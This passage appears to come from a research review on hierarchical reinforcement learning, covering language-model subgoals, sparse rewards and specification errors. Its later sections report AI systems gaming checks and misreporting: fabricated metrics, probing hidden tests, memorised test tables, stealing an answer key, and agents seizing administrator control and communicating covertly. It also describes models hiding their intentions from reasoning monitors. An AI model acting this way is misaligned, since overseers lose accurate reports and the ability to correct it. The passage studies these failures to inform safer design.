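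They trained on 1,000 recorded attempts per maze, about half of them successful. These are the success rates over 100 test trials:

| Method | Source of subgoals | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat learner | None | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation | Language model | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL | Learned from recordings | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | Language model | 68% | 55% |

The first and last rows use the same learning algorithm, so the large difference between them comes from the added reward. Gu and colleagues write that STO-RL consistently outperforms the alternatives, but in the medium maze, imitation with the same subgoals succeeded three points more often, though it took about 26 more steps on average. With 100 trials, that gap in success is too small to favor either method. STO-RL also did barely better in that maze than the recordings it learned from, 51% of which had reached the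 goal. On two easier grid worlds, every method found the shortest path, but STO-RL needed fewer training iterations.

For these results, STO-RL's designers divided continuous mazes into cells, wrote the map out as a grid of numbers, marked the goal, specified the format of the answer and chose a discount factor that suited the time limit. They also wrote the sparse reward, which required deciding how close the agent had to get to the goal to count as reaching it. HIRO's designers gave their agent coordinates but no information about walls, so STO-RL starts with more knowledge of the maze than HIRO did.

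With a complete map, a short program could calculate the exact walking distance from every cell to the goal, and that distance would make a better potential than three or four stages. These mazes therefore don't show that a language model can supply knowledge the designer lacks. A language model would be more useful for a task like making tea, where people can describe the stages in words but can't easily calculate a distance.

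Someone also has to check the language model's list of stages. Gu and colleagues give a list of four stages for the medium maze in which the third is a dead end, and the route to the goal goes directly from the second to the fourth. They tested lists from four language models and found that performance stayed competitive even when a list included a detour like this. STO-RL cannot correct such a list, which they name as a limitation. It trains a separate policy for each task.

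Other researchers use language models for narrower tasks. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the model to name options that the agent has already found. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent finds one option for moving from the right ladder to the middle ladder without the key, and another for the same trip with it. The language model gives both the same name, so the agent can reuse the first option instead of learning it twice. This addresses the multiplication of subgoals that Bagaria and colleagues complained about.

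The agent can find these options only because its designers defined five facts for it to track: whether the explorer is at each of three ladders, whether it is at the right-hand door, and whether it has the key. These facts are much like the list of objects h-DQN was given in 2016. The designers also wrote the prompts, set the bonus for completing an option at 100, and required a 95% success rate before the agent could store a skill.

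Yao and colleagues also use the language model to state preferences. They put a blue stone in the room and gave the instruction "Do not touch the stone." The model identifies the forbidden object, and a table links it to something the program can detect. Touching the stone then brings a penalty and ends the episode. The agent touched the stone many times before it stopped doing so, after about 1.5 million steps of experience.

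Stating a preference in one sentence is easier than writing a penalty term, but it works only for some preferences. It suits a rule like "Do not touch the stone", which names an object and allows no exceptions. With "Walk softly", which names no object, the designer would still have to decide how much speed to give up for a softer step.

Zhang and colleagues use a document that comes with their game and explains how to beat the monsters, rather than text written by a language model. The manager learns which sentence to use. With one monster, the agent won between 79% and 99% of games, depending on how the text was worded and ordered. With two monsters and natural wording, it won 30%, compared with 24% for the best earlier method and 83% for a planner with access to the game's simulator. The advice also didn't make up for the sparse reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict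 rewards and added its predictions to the worker's reward, and the win rate fell substantially without them.

### Evidence on labour saved

Hafner and colleagues name reduced human effort as a benefit of learning from sparse rewards, but they measure scores and training time instead. The three papers on language guidance report success rates, training speed or rule violations. None of the four papers records how many hours people spent on a specification or how many versions they tried, so their claims about saving work are based on what a person no longer has to write.

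Director's unchanged settings are useful indirect evidence that it reduces design work, because a designer who can reuse them needs less trial and error on each new task. But this evidence leaves out the work of finding those settings, and it doesn't show how long an engineer would have taken to write a good dense reward for the same tasks.

How long reward engineering takes depends partly on the length of each trial. Each Director run took up to 24 hours on one graphics card. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one card, so an engineer could try 96 versions of that reward in a day. The two tasks are very different, and Director learns from images, but faster simulation can also shorten reward engineering, even if the reward keeps all its terms.

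In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of engineers the same new tasks. One group would write dense rewards, and the other would use a hierarchical agent with a sparse reward. The researchers would count the working hours and training runs each group needed for its agents to meet the same standard, including any requirements for how they perform the tasks. Booth and colleagues' study of experts designing rewards shows that researchers can observe this work under controlled conditions.

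## How specification errors change when subgoals are learned

A designer who writes less of a specification has fewer chances to make a mistake in it. This suggests an argument that learned subgoals should reduce reward hacking:

- Each hand-written reward term is a proxy for what the designer wants, and an agent can exploit the difference.
- A sparse reward for finishing the task specifies the outcome itself.
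- An agent that learns its own subgoals can learn from the sparse reward, so the designer can drop the other terms.
- Fewer terms mean fewer errors to exploit.

Hafner and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument. They write that learning from sparse rewards leaves less room for reward hacking, but that researchers will still need to address it once hierarchical agents are more powerful and work around people.

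Learning subgoals appears to reduce specification errors because it leaves fewer reward terms to write by hand. If each term independently had a 5% chance of containing an exploitable mistake, a ten-term reward would contain at least one about 40% of the time. The same reasoning applies to shaping failures, such as the robot arm that flipped a brick instead of lifting it. The height term existed only to guide the search, so an agent that didn't need guidance could have done without it.

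But some terms prevent errors. The penalties in the walking robot's reward stop the robot from earning the forward-speed reward with a violent, lurching gait. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, proposes combining several rewards as a defence against hacking. Suppose a contact sensor and a camera each check whether a robot has delivered a parcel, and each has a 5% chance of a flaw that the robot can exploit. If the designer adds the two rewards, the robot can exploit a flaw in either one, and the chance of at least one flaw is about 10%. If the designer uses the lower of the two rewards, the robot needs a flaw in both, and the chance falls to 0.25%. These figures assume that the flaws are independent, but the paper cautions that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards at once.

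### Passing the check without doing the task

A sparse reward depends on a check that the agent has finished its task, and the agent may find a way to pass the check without finishing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the person watching.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language-model agents that write and run code. They aren't manager-worker systems, so they provide evidence only about the reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a task in which an agent had to train a classifier and report its performance. The visible checker confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. The language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

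In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

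| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The last row counts every passed check as a success, as a simple sparse reward would.

Longer tasks may be harder to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a small file parser to building an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Agents nearly always did well on the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs in place of a compiler. The gap between the two scores,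 measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Gaming explains only part of this gap, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but can't make the features work together also fails the hidden tests. Either way, a reward based on the visible tests would count a broken program as finished. This weakens the argument for hierarchies, which are meant for long tasks.

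Those results come from evaluations, but laboratories also report hacking during training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack its rewards, and in later simulations it attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. Rogero also summarizes OpenAI's account of agents that exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the system.

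The reward alone may not reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that an agent's pass rate and the share of passes that are hacks can rise together. Suppose 40% of an agent's answers are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass the check, so its average reward is 0.5. After more training, 35% are correct and 35% are wrong but pass. The reward has risen to 0.7 even though the agent now solves fewer problems.

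But better checks help. When Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, such as by removing access to the grader's files, the share of runs with an exploit fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards for models that answer questions about charts. A reward for the answer's format rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The accuracy gain per unit of reward was 0.17, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that took the answer itself into account.

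A sparse reward specifies the outcome almost exactly for some tasks and very poorly for others. In Director's maze, the simulator determines whether the robot is touching the target, so the agent has few ways to earn the reward without reaching the target. It is much harder to verify that a compiler works.

### What an outcome reward leaves out

Even a perfect check of the outcome doesn't cover damage done along the way. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The direct route takes 40 steps and knocks over a vase, while the route around the vase takes 50. At the start, the reward is worth 0.67 by the direct route and 0.61 by the longer one, so the robot learns to knock over the vase.

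The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" to penalize damage to each one. As a partial remedy, it mentions inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the reward it was given as an incomplete description of what the designer wants.

A missing term can also be a specification error. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to set social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The true reward balanced health, economic and political costs, but the agents' reward left out the political cost. A large agent learned to impose strict rules before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public might not have accepted such early restrictions.

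Dense rewards have the same problem, since none of the walking robot's ten terms covers vases either. But a designer who switches to a sparse reward and learned subgoals can lose some accidental protection. Penalties on energy and impact discourage violent movement, which also makes the robot less likely to damage its surroundings. Similarly, a person choosing waypoints as subgoals would probably lead the robot around the vase without thinking about it, whereas a manager that learns from the delivery reward would choose the faster route.

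The form of the subgoal could also matter. Director's subgoals describe the whole scene, so if the manager chose a scene with an intact vase, the worker would get slightly more reward for leaving the vase alone. Bagaria and colleagues' classifiers check only a few features, so they don't provide this protection. Even in Director the protection is weak, because the vase would affect only a small part of the goal reward, and the manager isn't rewarded for choosing scenes in which the vase is intact.

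### Errors between manager and worker

A hierarchy also adds its own rewards, which can have loopholes. Director's max-cosine formula closed one that would have let the worker earn full reward with tiny movements. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a fix for another, in a task where a two-legged robot plays soccer and the episode ends if it falls. The worker's usual reward was minus the distance to its subgoal. If the robot is 4 units away, it loses 4 at every step, so falling over immediately is better than staying up for another hundred steps. The researchers added the largest possible distance to the reward. If that distance is 10, the worker gets 6 per step instead of −4 and has a reason to stay upright.

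The same mistake in a hand-written reward can teach a robot to fall. Learning the subgoals didn't prevent the mistake, because a person still wrote the rule that rewards the worker for reaching them.

A worker can also maximize its goal reward and still harm the larger task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) addresses this by giving both levels the task reward, with adjustable weights at each level. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bases the worker's reward on its manager's advantage, a measure of how much better the manager's choice turned out than expected. It includes a proof that, in cooperative problems, workers that maximize this reward also maximize the overall objective. The proof concerns the objective as written, so if that objective is wrong, the workers will still help to maximize it.

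The manager may need extra rewards too. Srivastava and Jerath observe that a manager gets about a tenth as much experience as its worker and that its rewards are sparse and delayed, so it faces a version of the original problem. They give the manager an extra reward for reliable subgoals, which brings reward engineering back at the upper level.

Errors in these internal rewards are usually easier to notice than errors in the task reward. If the worker exploits its goal reward without reaching its subgoals, the agent tends to fail at the task, and the designer sees a low score. The manager also loses reward and may learn to choose different subgoals. But if the task reward is wrong, the manager gets a high score for the wrong behaviour and learns to choose subgoals that produce more of it.

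In Pong, Director's manager set a higher score on the scoreboard as a subgoal. *Concrete Problems* describes a hypothetical game in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. In that game, a Director worker could reach the same subgoal by tampering with the display. Learning the subgoal doesn't prevent this, because the display is still used as evidence of success.

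### Stronger optimizers and wrong rewards

Hierarchical agents are supposed to find rewards that flat agents miss. If the reward is wrong, the same ability could help them exploit it. Pan and colleagues tested how more capable agents respond to wrong rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and in an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents on them and measured performance by the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

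Performance on the true reward fell with five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size, because its behaviour changed. In one task, the agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars a little, but large ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic could keep moving.

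As an illustration, suppose 19 cars are on the highway doing 20 metres a second, and if another car merges, all 20 will travel at 16. The average speed is then 16 if the car merges and (19 × 20 + 0)/20 = 19 if it never moves, so a reward for average speed favours never moving. A small agent may fail to find this solution, in which case its limited ability hides the error in the reward.

Larger agents did not always do worse. In the Atari game, one reward encouraged the agent to keep its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points, which were the true reward. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. With another Atari reward, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did, so network size is only one measure of how strongly an agent optimizes.

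Newer tests with language models give mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their performance on visible and hidden tests, though even the best had some gap. Rogero cites two other studies in which stronger models generally hacked more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that, in a single test environment, hacking appears only above a certain model size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

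These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a stronger model can solve more tasks honestly but may also be better at finding a shortcut when a task is still too hard. In one of Thaman's tasks, the honest method took about eight commands, while copying the answer from one of the grader's files took two. Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that hacking increased with difficulty for most of the five models tested.

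The effect of training on an exploitable reward is clearer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, used exploits in 13.9% of Thaman's runs. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model but learned mostly from examples, used them in 0.6%. Other parts of their training also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Qi and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they compared one model before and after training on hackable environments.

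More search doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Zhao and colleagues put each coding agent inside an outer loop that decided which draft to improve next. The typical gap never disappeared as the search continued, and the worst gaps often grew. Like a manager, the outer loop chooses what to work on, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn to set subgoals.

None of these tests compared a learned hierarchy with a flat agent on the same faulty reward. A hierarchy could make exploits more or less likely. A manager with an exploration bonus may reach loopholes that random actions would almost never find, but restricting it to a set of subgoals may exclude an exploit that needs an unusual sequence of actions. The hierarchy doesn't correct the reward in either case, so it is risky to assume that an agent that looks safe with a weak learner will stay safe with a better one.

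### Judging less often, and more carefully

The most promising argument for hierarchy as a safety measure is that it could reduce how often people have to judge the agent. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose reward would ideally reflect how happy someone would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training attempt, so designers use an easier check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then hide the mess or cause damage that the check doesn't measure.

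Under this proposal, people carefully judge only the manager. The manager may be able to learn from very few judgements because it doesn't have to learn the details, while the worker practises without any.

In a maze experiment by Cristea-Platon and colleagues, keeping a trained worker cut Director's training from 1.92 million steps to 220,000, or from 640 episodes of 3,000 steps to about 73. If a person spent two hours judging each episode, the work would fall from 1,280 hours to about 147. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that one judgement per episode would teach the manager as much as the experiment's rewards did, which the experiment did not test.

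The sparse reward in this proposal comes from a careful inspection, which is done rarely because it takes a lot of effort, but which can account for broken vases and hidden dirt. The reward in Director's maze is sparse because it is given only for a simple event, touching a target, and nothing else affects it. Learned subgoals reduce specification errors most if designers use the effort they save to judge outcomes more thoroughly.

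*Concrete Problems* also cautions in a footnote that workers may act against the manager's real goals, just as the manager may act against those of the people who trained it. A person who judges only the final result may not know which level went wrong.

### What a person can check in a subgoal

Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures Director decodes from its subgoals to investigate failures afterwards, and in some situations a person or an automated monitor could intervene while the agent is running. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could correct an agent at the level of its subgoals, though they note that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret.

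A person would find it difficult to supervise the subgoals live in Director's maze, because the manager chooses about six a second. They could review a recording or a sample instead. An automated monitor could examine every subgoal, but somebody would have to specify what it should detect.

Pictures of subgoals would expose some errors better than others. If a hierarchical agent controlled the merging car, a subgoal showing it parked on the ramp beside fast-moving traffic would be a useful warning. A picture of a higher Pong score wouldn't show whether the agent planned to win points or tamper with the display. The pictures also omit speeds, so they might not show that a robot will move violently to reach an acceptable position.

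Hafner and colleagues did not test whether people could use the decoded subgoal images to detect or prevent failures. They interpreted examples themselves, mostly from agents that were doing well. Researchers could run such a test by adapting a task from Pan and colleagues, in which a detector is given a trusted agent with moderate performance and must decide whether another agent is behaving abnormally. They could give some human judges the subgoal images and others only a video of the agent's behaviour, then compare how many faulty agents each group caught.

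Watching behaviour alone can miss a great deal. Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, even though it would attack other systems to get a high score. Written reasoning can help, but Thaman found an explicit rationale in only 72% of hacking episodes.

Using such evidence as a training signal creates another risk. Rogero reports that when developers penalize models for what a monitor finds in their written reasoning, the models can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to hack. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against this reasoning, and would worry more if future models showed far fewer visible problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. A manager penalized for suspicious-looking subgoals might similarly learn to choose latent states that decode into harmless-looking pictures but still lead the worker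 to the same result.
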